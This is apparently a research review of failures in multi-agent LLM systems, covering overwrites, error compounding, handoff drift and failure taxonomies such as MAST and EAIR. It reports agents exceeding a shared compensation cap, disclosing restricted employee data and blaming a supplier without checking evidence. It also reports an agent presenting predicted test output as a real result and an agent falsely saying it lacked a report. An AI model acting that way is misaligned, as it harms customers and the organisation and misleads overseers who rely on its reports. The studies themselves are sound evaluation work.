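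Even without taking turns, parallel agents did much better when they received each other's requests. With this information, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 56% of contradictory tasks. The gain didn't come purely from better teamwork, because either agent could then attempt both tasks itself. This arrangement also used 2.74 times as many tokens as a single agent. Agents with a message channel could have sent each other the same requests, but the best of the four messaging arrangements reached only 32%. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents usually discussed the right topics but often read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

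A simple check for overlapping edits would have caught only some of the failures. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination passed both sets. Nearly all of these produced a merge conflict, so software could at least have stopped and asked for another attempt. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the code merged cleanly, so the check would have missed that the two halves disagreed about a name, a function's inputs or the data format.

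Even when agents took turns, the second agent overwrote its predecessor's work in 23% of handoffs on contradictory tasks. Across both types of task, showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the overwrite rate from 15% to 30%. In the transcripts, agents often seemed to mistake their partner's edits for failed attempts at their own task. These agents had current information and broke no ordering rule, so they seem to have misjudged what their partner was trying to do.

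Coordination also varies widely between models. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports a November experiment in which agents had a shared store but no instruction to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 trials and the much smaller GPT-5-nano in 45 of 49, while one of Google's Pro models never did. In the main study, the differences came mostly from whether agents wrote anything to the store.

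Some systems combine ordering rules with the agents' own judgment. In *CoAgent*, Lyu and Zhang (2026) built software that tells an agent when another agent's write conflicts with its work. The agent then decides whether its plan still holds and repairs only the affected parts. On ten sets of tasks with frequent conflicts, the system stayed within 5% of the accuracy of running the agents one at a time and was 1.4 times as fast. Conventional locking and end-of-job checks lost almost all of the speed gained by working in parallel.

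Du and colleagues' system, Relic, lets agents propose working rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface, and enforces the rules that the group adopts. New groups of agents passed 25.4% of test cases without inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read inherited rules, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. This suggests that knowing the rules helps agents, but that they don't always follow them without enforcement.

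### Groups that share facts instead of files

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment that involved no shared code. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and all the facts together pointed to the right option.

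When some facts were known to only one agent in a group, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Concurrency control would not have closed this gap, because the facts did not change and no agent overwrote another's work. The groups failed to bring out what only one member knew, or gave it too little weight. Anthropic notes that human groups have the same weakness.

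In another of the company's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. In the largest groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 code changes, but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate is little evidence that the agents' parts combined into a good game.

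An early version of the game experiment also showed that agents can collide because they make the same choices. When 30 agents started work at the same time, 18 gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Using copies of one model may reduce conflicts over style, but it makes this kind of collision more likely.

### One writer or many?

In 2025, Yan advised developers to avoid parallel agents by default and use one agent that works through the task in order. That agent can then consider its earlier choices when it makes new ones. For tasks too long for one context, Yan suggested using another model to condense the history into its key details and decisions.

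Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published the next day, describes a design that seems to contradict this advice, in which a lead agent directs subagents that search in parallel. On an internal test, a system with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. For example, it found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the work, while the single agent failed.

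The multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens. A single agent allowed to use more tokens might achieve part of the same gain, although it would eventually fill its context window.

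The two posts disagree less than they seem to. Research subagents mostly read, so they have little to overwrite. Anthropic considered most coding tasks a poor fit for multi-agent systems at the time, because fewer parts can proceed independently and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Its research agents also had trouble dividing up their work. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then taught the lead agent to give each subagent a clear goal, limits and an output format.

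Yan (2026) revised the earlier advice in April in *Multi-Agents*. Cognition had found several ways to use more than one agent on a task. In most of them, a single agent does the writing while others review its work or give advice. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe.

The reviewer works best when it starts without the coding agent's context, because it has to question the coding agent's choices. Yan's 2025 recommendation that agents share everything suits a second writing agent, which needs to know about earlier choices to stay consistent with them.

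Cognition also lets a manager agent divide large jobs among other agents. Yan reports that manager agents tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and to act as if the other agents had the same information when they did not. Until engineers worked on the problem, agents also did not pass on discoveries that mattered to the rest of the team. Yan still considers networks of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction".

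Yan's account draws on experience with Cognition's own product and includes no controlled comparison with a single agent. Other tests of lead agents give mixed results. On CooperBench, the best released team with a lead did better than the best released pair of equals. But when Mediratta and colleagues had one Opus 4.8 agent delegate both tasks to subagents, it solved 58% of the contradictory tasks, compared with 62% when it did the work itself. For the open models, delegating lowered the average from 60% to 46%.

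The single-writer rule also requires someone to control all the writers. In a large company, hundreds of developers may each send an agent into the same codebase with an unrelated request. Mediratta and colleagues point out that making every agent wait its turn would be impractical. Even the small online shop needs more than one writer, because the warehouse has to record shipments while the refund agent records cancellations.

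## How reasonable steps add up to a wrong result

Reasonable steps in a chain can add up to a wrong result even when agents take turns and never overwrite each other's work. Later agents can treat an error as fact, as when they all build on the support agent's outdated "not shipped". Meaning can change at a handoff, so that "the customer might accept store credit" becomes "the customer accepted store credit". Actions that the rules allow individually can also break a system-level constraint when combined. Such a constraint, for example a total spending limit, applies to the whole workflow and cannot be fully checked at any single step.

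### How small error rates add up

Suppose that each step has a probability p of introducing an error, independently of the other steps. All n steps are correct with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is:

P(error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step has a 2% chance of error, a chain of 20 steps has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error. A check after each step that catches and corrects a share d of the errors reduces the error rate per step from p to p(1 − d). With d = 80%, the rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one error in the chain falls to about 8%.

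| Steps | No checks | Checks that catch 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 33% |

With these checks, a chain can be five times as long for about the same risk.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit on the risk of failure in this kind of model. If n agents make independent errors on separate subtasks, and one uncorrected error spoils the result, the group is at most n times as likely to fail as a single agent. In the example, 20 steps raise the 2% risk about 17-fold without checks and about 4-fold with them.

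Steps in real workflows rarely fail independently. Suppose instead that one run in 50 starts with an outdated refund policy, and that all 20 steps rely on it. Each step is still wrong 2% of the time, and the average run still contains 0.4 errors. But now only 2% of runs contain any errors, and those runs contain 20 errors each. A check that consults the same outdated policy would catch none of these errors, even if it caught 80% of ordinary mistakes in testing.

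One error can also make the next more likely. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a false claim in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In chains, the share rose in steps as the claim moved from one agent to the next. In other arrangements, an agent may receive the same claim from several other agents. If each repetition has a 20% chance of persuading it, three repetitions have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). The agent may treat them as three separate confirmations, even though they all come from one source.

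### When later steps repair an error

The formula gives the chance that an error occurs, but an error doesn't always spoil the result. To find out what happens after an error, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 614 pairs of workflow runs. In one run of each pair, they damaged the information taken from an attachment, for example by swapping the columns of a table. They kept the agents' roles and instructions the same. The runs used three models (GPT-5-mini, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B) and 32 tasks with attachments such as spreadsheets, documents, images and audio files.

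Each run's trace was reduced to a list of events, such as which agent acted, which tool it called and whether the call succeeded. The distance between two runs is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. Identical lists have a distance of 0. If the clean run has three events and the damaged run keeps those and adds six more, the distance is 6/9, or 0.67.

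The table shows how the damaged runs compared with the clean ones.

| | Same final answer | Different final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequence of events | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different sequence of events | 40.3% | 39.9% |

The damage changed the answer in about 55% of runs, and in more than a quarter of those the sequence of events showed no sign of it. In one case, a watermark on an image left the agents and tool calls unchanged, but the final list of fractions was missing some entries. In another, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells led the agents to repeat calculations and check facts, so they took nine steps instead of three but still reached the same answer.

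"Same answer" means the answer matched the clean run's, which may have been wrong. Repeating a clean run sometimes changed the sequence slightly, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

How early the runs diverged depended on the type of damage. Misaligned columns or unreadable text tended to change a run within its first tenth. A subtly wrong number could pass through the early steps and change the sequence only when an agent used it in a calculation or comparison. Of the runs that diverged, 80.6% used different agents or tools or reordered the steps, 37.4% went on longer, and 25.3% stopped early.

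Runs that diverged and recovered used a median of 1.5 times as many tokens as the clean run, while runs with silent errors used no extra tokens. However, only 16.3% of runs that used more than twice the normal number of tokens ended with a correct answer. GPT-5-mini diverged and recovered in 48.6% of its runs, compared with 35.4% for LLaMA-3.1-70B.

Mazhar and colleagues did not test stale information, but an outdated shipping status probably resembles the subtly wrong number more than the stray symbols.

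Later steps can also do further damage, as when the clean-up program in the AWS outage deleted the outdated plan that was in force.

### What "17 times" measures

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also cites measured error-amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. Their similarity to the 17-fold and 4-fold increases in the simple model is a coincidence.

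The factors come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work separately, and a final step combines their results. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. Decentralised agents debate with each other, and hybrid teams have a lead agent but also let the other agents communicate directly to some extent. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and the same total token budget.

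The table gives the average success rates and the reported factors. The middle column divides each arrangement's failure rate by the single agent's.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent | Reported amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
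| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

In the paper's analysis of all 260 combinations, the factor of 17.2 is "trace-level" error amplification, derived from the tokens in the agents' traces. It doesn't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often. The analysis of the first 180 combinations nevertheless defines the factor as a relative probability of failure.

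Other measurements in the paper support a more modest version of the claim. Teams in which agents checked each other's work made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralised teams left out information they needed 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.1% for independent teams. A lead agent that compares results seems to catch errors, but centralised teams took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded no more often overall.

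The type of task made a much larger difference. Centralised teams scored about 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where separate agents can study revenue, costs and competitors before one of them combines the findings. On a planning test based on Minecraft, where each crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents. The fixed budget may explain part of the drop, because every agent in a team had fewer tokens to reason with.

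### Meaning lost at handoffs

An agent can also receive accurate information and distort it when handing it off. Rohit Krishnan describes a simulated example in *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (2026), on the blog Strange Loop Canon. Five agents ran operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance at the fictional company Helios Field Services. They had to handle an outage at Clearwater Medical, an important customer, as evidence arrived over several rounds.

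A decision to hold an approval caused the outage. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" without mentioning that decision. The engineering agent read this and wrote only about the order of releases. The operations agent then read the engineering agent's text and changed the work order to "monitoring". By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause of the outage.

The decisive evidence reached all five agents in the fifth round, but none of them changed its account. The clock for the customer's service agreement ended up stopped in the billing system, although the outage had lasted long enough to require a credit and a review. Krishnan suspects that the agents preferred their own earlier accounts and were reluctant to go beyond their job descriptions.

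A single agent given the same scenario did not lose the cause, so dividing the work into roles seems to have mattered. But Krishnan does not name the model or report how many runs produced the effect. Several earlier versions of the scenario did not produce it. For example, the agents were more careful when the test looked like an invitation to lie, and they stayed consistent when they could all see one shared document. The simulation shows that this kind of drift can happen, but not how often.

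Each Helios agent was in effect summarising a summary. If each summary keeps a given detail with probability r, the detail survives k successive summaries with probability r^k. If r is 90%, the detail has a 59% chance of surviving five summaries.

A single agent can lose details in the same way when its software compresses a long context. Suppose the shop's manager tells an agent in the morning to get approval for refunds above $50. Hours later, the software condenses the history into a page about recent cases. If the page leaves out the rule, the agent keeps working without it, and nothing in its context shows that a rule is missing.

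### How a tentative opinion becomes an approval

Some details are much easier to lose than others. In *EAIR* (October 2026), Ma, Shukla and colleagues from LMU Munich, Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame measured this in one of five simulated workplaces. They ran every workplace with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 397B.

In this workplace, a customer wants an 18% discount for renewing a contract. A finance manager says in a meeting that they are personally inclined to support it, but the pricing committee, which has the authority to decide, has not received the request. Only the first of six agents sees the meeting transcript. It writes a summary, which other agents use to update the customer record and the sales forecast and to draft an email to the customer. The process then runs a second time.

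The table shows how often three of the documents misstated each kind of information.

| Information | First summary | First customer record | Second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| How tentative the manager's opinion was | 93.8% | 54.9% | 60.9% |
| Whether anyone had decided on the discount | 2.1% | 28.7% | 39.6% |
| Whether anyone had submitted the request | 6.2% | 10.0% | 39.6% |
| What the discount covered | 0% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

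The first summary almost always dropped the manager's hesitation but rarely invented a decision. False decisions first appeared most often in the customer record. Its status field had only four options, none of which fit a personal opinion from someone without authority, and its notes were limited to 200 characters. In 50 runs, the customer record and the summary disagreed when an agent had to combine them. The agent chose the more definite version 41 times and the less definite one nine times, and never pointed out the contradiction.

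In 38 of 150 runs (25.3%), the final email misstated whether the company had approved or submitted the discount. A document went wrong along the way in 96 runs, and later agents stopped the problem before it reached the customer in 60 of them. In 35 of those 60, the sales agent caught it when deciding whether to send the email.

Adding four fields to the customer record, including some about the approver, didn't help. The final email was wrong in 12 of 30 runs with the extra fields and 9 of 30 without them, a difference that may be due to chance. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents treated a completed approval field as evidence that a review had taken place. Removing the time pressure reduced wrong emails to five, but this was partly because the agents sent fewer emails.

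Ma and colleagues call this kind of failure "information-state drift". Their definition also covers agents that use different versions of the same record, as when support issues a refund based on a balance that finance has already updated. However, the experiment tested only changes in meaning, so the 25.3% does not show how often stale records cause harm.

### When permitted actions break a shared limit

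In another simulated workplace, one customer contacts five service agents over a single quarter and asks each for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent can pay up to $20 without approval, but company policy limits the total to $40 per customer per quarter. If all five agents paid $20, the customer would receive $100 without any agent exceeding its own limit.

If each of n agents can spend up to L, their individual limits guarantee a shared cap C only when:

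n × L ≤ C

If five agents share a $40 cap, each could pay no more than $8. That limit would rule out a fair $15 credit for one bad experience. To allow larger payments safely, the company needs to check the running total.

The agents exceeded the cap through permitted payments in 47 of 60 runs, or 78.3%. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had used up the $40 cap. The billing agent checked the total and paid another $10. The service-recovery agent then saw that the total was $50 and added $15, bringing it to $65.

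As that run shows, missing information about earlier payments can't explain all the failures. The total went over the cap in 48 runs, including one that did not meet the full definition of this failure. In 68.8% of these runs, the agent that crossed the cap already had the earlier total in its context. But only 12.5% of the 48 agents that crossed the cap had searched for the policy, and just one acknowledged the cap.

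The agents also had reasons not to check the payment history. Checking took six simulated minutes, and they had only six to ten to resolve each case. Larger payments raised their customer satisfaction scores, and no software enforced the cap. When the researchers increased the pressure to meet performance targets, failures rose from 21 of 30 runs to 26 of 30. The 78.3% therefore measures how agents behave when their incentives work against an unenforced rule, and it may be much higher than the rate in a well-run company.

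A system-level constraint can also get lost when a lead agent divides up a task. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams that used the same model. Ten tasks involved writing business proposals, and two involved writing software. One of the programs had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the cheapest program would miss many cases.

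On average, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. The researchers attribute this partly to agents that focused on narrow parts of a problem and dropped the wider ethical constraints. Agents that followed the guidelines also failed to correct those that did not. In the proposal tasks, when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it.

Single agents refused to write proposals more often, which raised their ethics scores, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap for Claude Opus 4.1. The gap was 2.92 points on a seven-point scale, and 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Shen and colleagues designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, and they don't claim that every model shows the gap. Review by agents alone did not close it.

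### What counts as an interaction failure

A broken rule doesn't prove that the interaction between agents was to blame. Ma and colleagues count a case as an interaction failure only if it meets four criteria:

- There is a point where agents or their records interact, such as a handoff, a review or a shared budget.
- The interaction contributes to the violation. For example, it introduces an error, makes it worse, or lets it through despite a check assigned to that point.
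- The organisation's rule is actually broken at the point that matters, such as when the money leaves the account or the email reaches the customer.
- Specific steps in the trace support this explanation.

These criteria exclude some cases that look similar. If an agent reveals private data to an assistant, but the assistant doesn't pass it on, the workflow has prevented the failure. If one agent invents a figure and another repeats it with its source and caveats intact, the mistake belongs to the first agent alone. That mistake can become an interaction failure if the next record marks the figure as "verified" and this leads to a real violation. The shop's $80 loss is a borderline case, because the handoff passed on the shipping status accurately but lengthened the gap before the payment.

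The table gives the main failure rates for all five workplaces. The figure for the outage report covers only runs in which a powerful executive supplied the false explanation.

| Workplace | What counted as a failure | Runs with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Service credits | Permitted payments together exceeded the cap | 47 of 60 (78.3%) |
| Outage report | The official report gave the wrong cause | 45 of 120 (37.5%) |
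| Discount request | The customer's email misstated the approval or submission | 38 of 150 (25.3%) |
| Employee records and other restricted data | Private information reached someone without permission | 70 of 90 (77.8%) |
| Contract review | The contract went to a reviewer who could not see the necessary policies | 149 of 240 (62.1%) |

The outage report shows how an error can pass for a fact. An internal change had caused the outage, but a colleague blamed an outside supplier. The reviewing agent publicly blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern, and in 20.0% when the colleague was a vice-president with power over the reviewer's staffing and evaluation.

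The main difference was whether the reviewer looked at the evidence. Across all 480 runs, including those with other colleagues, 37 of the 42 reviewers that opened no relevant record blamed the supplier, compared with 2 of the 438 that opened at least one. The vice-president's cases also closed fastest, so a manager who tracked only speed would have preferred the runs with the most errors.

In the restricted-data workplace, an assistant asked a specialist agent for information on behalf of an employee. The specialist could ask who the employee was and what they were allowed to see, but it never did. It disclosed restricted information in 73 runs, and the assistant passed it on in 70 of them.

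The contract workplace had a high failure rate but few serious outcomes. A lead agent chose the reviewer based on how capable each candidate claimed to be, and often passed over the only one with access to company policy. But in just six of the 240 runs, the workflow failed to identify the most important flaw, lost every warning about it and still approved the contract.

No model was safest in all five workplaces. The failure rates are hard to compare across workplaces because each had its own pressures and definition of failure. Several used only one scenario, such as a single outage or contract, so other scenarios could produce quite different rates.

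### Finding and repairing the weak point

Ma and colleagues also tested whether agents could diagnose and repair these failures. An auditing agent reads the trace along with the organisation's policies, without being told which failure the workplace was built to produce. It has to identify where the failure arose and cite the steps that support its explanation. A second agent then changes the workflow, and a third reviews the change. The researchers rerun the workflow to see whether the failure has gone and the agents can still do their jobs.

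In a test on 100 traces, 44 contained the failure the researchers were looking for. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected a problem in all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56, although some of these may have been real failures of another kind. For 80 of its 81 findings, the steps it cited were in the trace, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote an ordinary free-text report. Grok 4.20 Reasoning, used as the auditor instead, detected problems in only 18 of the 44.

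The auditor also examined 100 traces from systems the researchers had not built. In one, an agent could not run a test because a software library was missing, so it described the output it expected. The planning agent mistook this prediction for a real result and declared the program fixed. In another, a lead agent asked for a count of edits up to June 2023. The searching agent returned a total that included edits as late as 2025, and the lead agent gave that total as the answer.

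The researchers reran each repaired workplace 20 times. The original failure recurred in only three of the 100 runs, all in the discount workplace. Compensation stayed within the $40 cap every time. For the restricted data, the repair sent the employee's permissions with each request. This prevented every unauthorised disclosure, and the assistant continued to answer. For the outage report, an independent check of the evidence stopped agents from wrongly blaming the supplier.

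These results are promising, but the test was small. Each repair was tested with only one model, and a repaired workflow that still failed 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 20 runs in a row. New audits of the repaired workflows also produced 30 other findings, including problems in nine of the 20 service-credit runs, even though payments stayed under the cap.

The discount workplace may have been the hardest to repair because its failure depended on what someone's words meant. Ordinary code can add up payments or compare a request with a list of permissions, but someone has to judge whether "I'm inclined to support it" counts as an approval.

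## How common these failures are and how they are traced

No published figure gives the share of workflow failures that come from stale information or conflicting readings of instructions. Experiments such as EAIR and CooperBench put agents in deliberately difficult situations, so their failure rates don't show how often such situations arise in ordinary work. Surveys of failed runs come closer, but their categories don't correspond to these two faults.

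### What MAST counted

The most quoted survey is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. They studied 150 traces from groups of agents working on tasks such as programming and mathematics, and used their notes on what went wrong to define 14 types of failure. After comparing a language model's judgments with those of people, they used the model to label a much larger set. According to *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), the full collection has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The agents ran on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which newer models have long since replaced.

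The human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This measure compares how often people agreed, p_o, with how often they would agree by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If two people would agree on half of the labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed on 94%. This high agreement shows only that people applied the 14 labels consistently. None of the labels is specific to stale information or divergent readings.

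The 14 types fall into three categories: system design, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. Two figures circulate for inter-agent misalignment because the paper's second version gives 36.94% and its third, which has a larger set of traces, gives 32.3%. In each version the three categories add up to 100%, so these are shares of all labelled failures, not of runs, and a run with four labels counts four times.

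The table breaks down the 32.3%.

| Type of inter-agent misalignment | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| The conversation restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information | 0.8% |

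*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) prints the same numbers but presents them, apparently by mistake, as rates in its own agents' runs.

In the largest type, a single agent reasons its way to one action and then takes another. A few other types are closer to the two faults. Failing to ask for clarification can lead to divergent readings, and withheld or ignored information can leave an agent relying on outdated information. Together with lost conversation history, which MAST lists under system design at 2.8%, these types make up 12.3% of the labelled failures. The true share could be higher, because if an agent approved a refund based on an old record, an annotator might label the failure as incorrect verification or see nothing wrong.

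### The claim that 37% are "state failures"

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail on State, Not on Reasoning*, Zhu (2026) claims that 37% of multi-agent failures are state failures, such as stale reads and divergent views, rather than reasoning errors. Zhu is a co-founder of TierZero AI, which sells agents for running software systems. The number is MAST's 36.94% for inter-agent misalignment. Zhu renames this category "coordination failures" and says it consists mostly of problems with keeping shared data in sync.

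MAST does not support that description, because the category also covers ignored messages, missing clarification and derailed conversations. It also includes contradictions between an agent's reasoning and its action, which are about the closest thing on the list to a reasoning error. Zhu also pairs the second version's percentage with the third version's 1,600 traces. The article gives failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for systems "in production", while slides by Yang and colleagues give almost the same range for benchmarks.

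Zhu's broader point may still be right, although the 37% is not evidence for it. A company could easily spend weeks rewriting prompts when the problem is that two agents hold different versions of a record.

Academic papers have also used MAST's labels loosely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes type 2.4 as "state desynchronization", but in MAST, type 2.4 is withholding information, the rarest type in the table.

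### Incomplete information in Silo-Bench

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent in a group of 2 to 100 one piece of a dataset and asked the group to work out something about the whole, such as its largest number. A run succeeded only if every agent submitted the right answer. Average success rates were 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

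The researchers classified 301 of their 1,620 runs. In 37.2% of these, an agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough of the others (premature submission). In 29.9%, the agents submitted different answers (consensus failure). In 28.6%, an agent had all the data but miscalculated. Many runs had more than one of these problems, including 67 with both premature submission and consensus failure.

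These percentages can easily be misread because just over half of the 301 runs succeeded. If no successful run counted as premature, an agent submitted too early in 112 of the 148 failures, or 76%. The sample also isn't typical of the whole experiment, since its success rate is well above any model's average.

In their slides, Yang and colleagues attribute the premature submissions to missing synchronisation barriers and the consensus failures to conflicting states that arose at the same time. A synchronisation barrier makes every process wait until all have reached the same point. In one run, an agent submitted 208 after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, when the right answer was 114. A barrier that held back answers until all the data had arrived would probably have prevented this.

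But that agent's information was incomplete, not outdated. The data in Silo-Bench never changed, and the agents worked in rounds, with messages from one round arriving at the start of the next. Some updates may have been lost in the runs that used shared files, because one agent could overwrite another's file. The consensus failures are not clear cases of agents reading instructions differently either. In one run, 86 of 100 agents submitted 146 and the rest submitted 11 other values, but they disagreed about the answer to a well-defined calculation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that current evaluations can't separate failures of ability from failures of concurrency.

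### Broad categories and silent failures

Newer surveys have the same difficulty. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, using models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its four categories includes both agents acting on a wrong or stale picture of what the other side holds and parties having records that disagree. The same category also includes asking another agent for something it doesn't have and filing work before a reply arrives.

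*STAGE-Claw* (2026) puts 69.7% of failed runs in a category that includes choosing the wrong source of truth. The category also covers time zones, deadlines, duplicate entries and irrelevant information. One run can belong to several categories.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) avoids artificial tasks by using reports from real projects. It collects 1,196 failures from 229 repositories on GitHub, where developers share code and discuss bugs. By its mapping, 63% belonged to types that have no counterpart in MAST, so MAST's percentages may not apply to everyday engineering. Failures involving tools, outside services and infrastructure were especially common. Li and colleagues warn that the counts partly reflect what people can observe and choose to report. Developers will report a tool that crashes, but they may miss a refund based on a five-minute-old shipping status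 because it can look like a normal refund.

*When Errors Become Narratives* analyses 22 incident reports from one production system. In these incidents, no task visibly failed and every detector kept showing normal operation. People discovered the problems hours to months later.

Silent failures can distort a survey badly. Suppose that stale information causes a share s of all failures, and that people notice a fraction d_s of those failures and a fraction d_o of the others. The share they observe is:

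observed share = s × d_s / [s × d_s + (1 − s) × d_o]

If stale information causes 20% of failures, but people notice only 20% of those and 80% of the rest, stale information will account for 5.9% of the failures in the survey.

### Why the faulty step looks right

In the shop's trace, a lookup returns "not shipped" at 10:00 and a refund payment follows at 10:05. The refund was wrong because the warehouse had recorded the shipment at 10:02, an update neither agent saw. If the parcel had never shipped, the refund would have been correct and the trace would have been identical, because the log records what an agent read but not whether it was still true when the agent acted.

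*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) compares tool results to a computer's cached copies and suggests recording each result's source and dependencies.

The traces seldom contain a second reading of the source that would expose the change. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no trace in which an agent fetched a source again to check another agent's factual claim. In one run, an antitrust agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent, which the antitrust agent had never contacted, had the report. An investigator had to check what each agent held to find this out. The messages alone did not show whether the false statement was a mistake or a lie.

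Conflicting readings of an instruction are also hard to spot because the log shows that an agent followed the instruction but not how else the agent could have read it.

### Asking a language model to find the mistake

Reading traces by hand is slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts find the decisive mistake in 184 failed runs, which took about 84 hours in all. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their annotations as uncertain. The researchers then used these runs as a benchmark, Who&When, to test whether a language model could find the mistakes.

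They call an agent's action at one step of a failed run a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later steps adjust, would make the run succeed. If several actions qualify, the earliest one counts.

This definition works well for a wrong calculation but gives odd results for the shop, where the answer depends on which alternatives the investigator allows. The lookup at 10:00 was accurate, so there seems to be nothing to correct. Replacing the payment at 10:05 with another lookup would have saved the $80, so the decisive error is the refund agent's, even though it relied on an accurate report. But if the support agent could have put a hold on the order at 10:00, the decisive error moves back to the support agent.

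Changing either agent's reading of "refund recent orders" to match the other's would have prevented the conflict. Under the earliest-step rule, the support agent is at fault only because it acted first. The manager could have settled the matter but isn't one of the agents.

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods of finding the mistake in a log, mainly with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Agent accuracy is how often the model named the right agent, and step accuracy is how often it named the exact step of the mistake. The table gives percentages for runs where the model did not know the right answer to the original task. Some of the systems were built automatically and ran for no more than ten steps, while the hand-built system, Magentic-One, ran for up to 130.

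| Method | Right agent, automatic systems | Right agent, hand-built system | Right step, automatic systems | Right step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

On the automatic systems, every method was worse than a random guess at finding the step. In averages that include runs where the model was given the right answer, reading the whole log was best at finding the agent (53.5%) but found the step only about 9% of the time. Reading step by step was best at finding the step (14.2%) and found the agent about 32% of the time. The two best figures are often quoted together, although they come from different methods.

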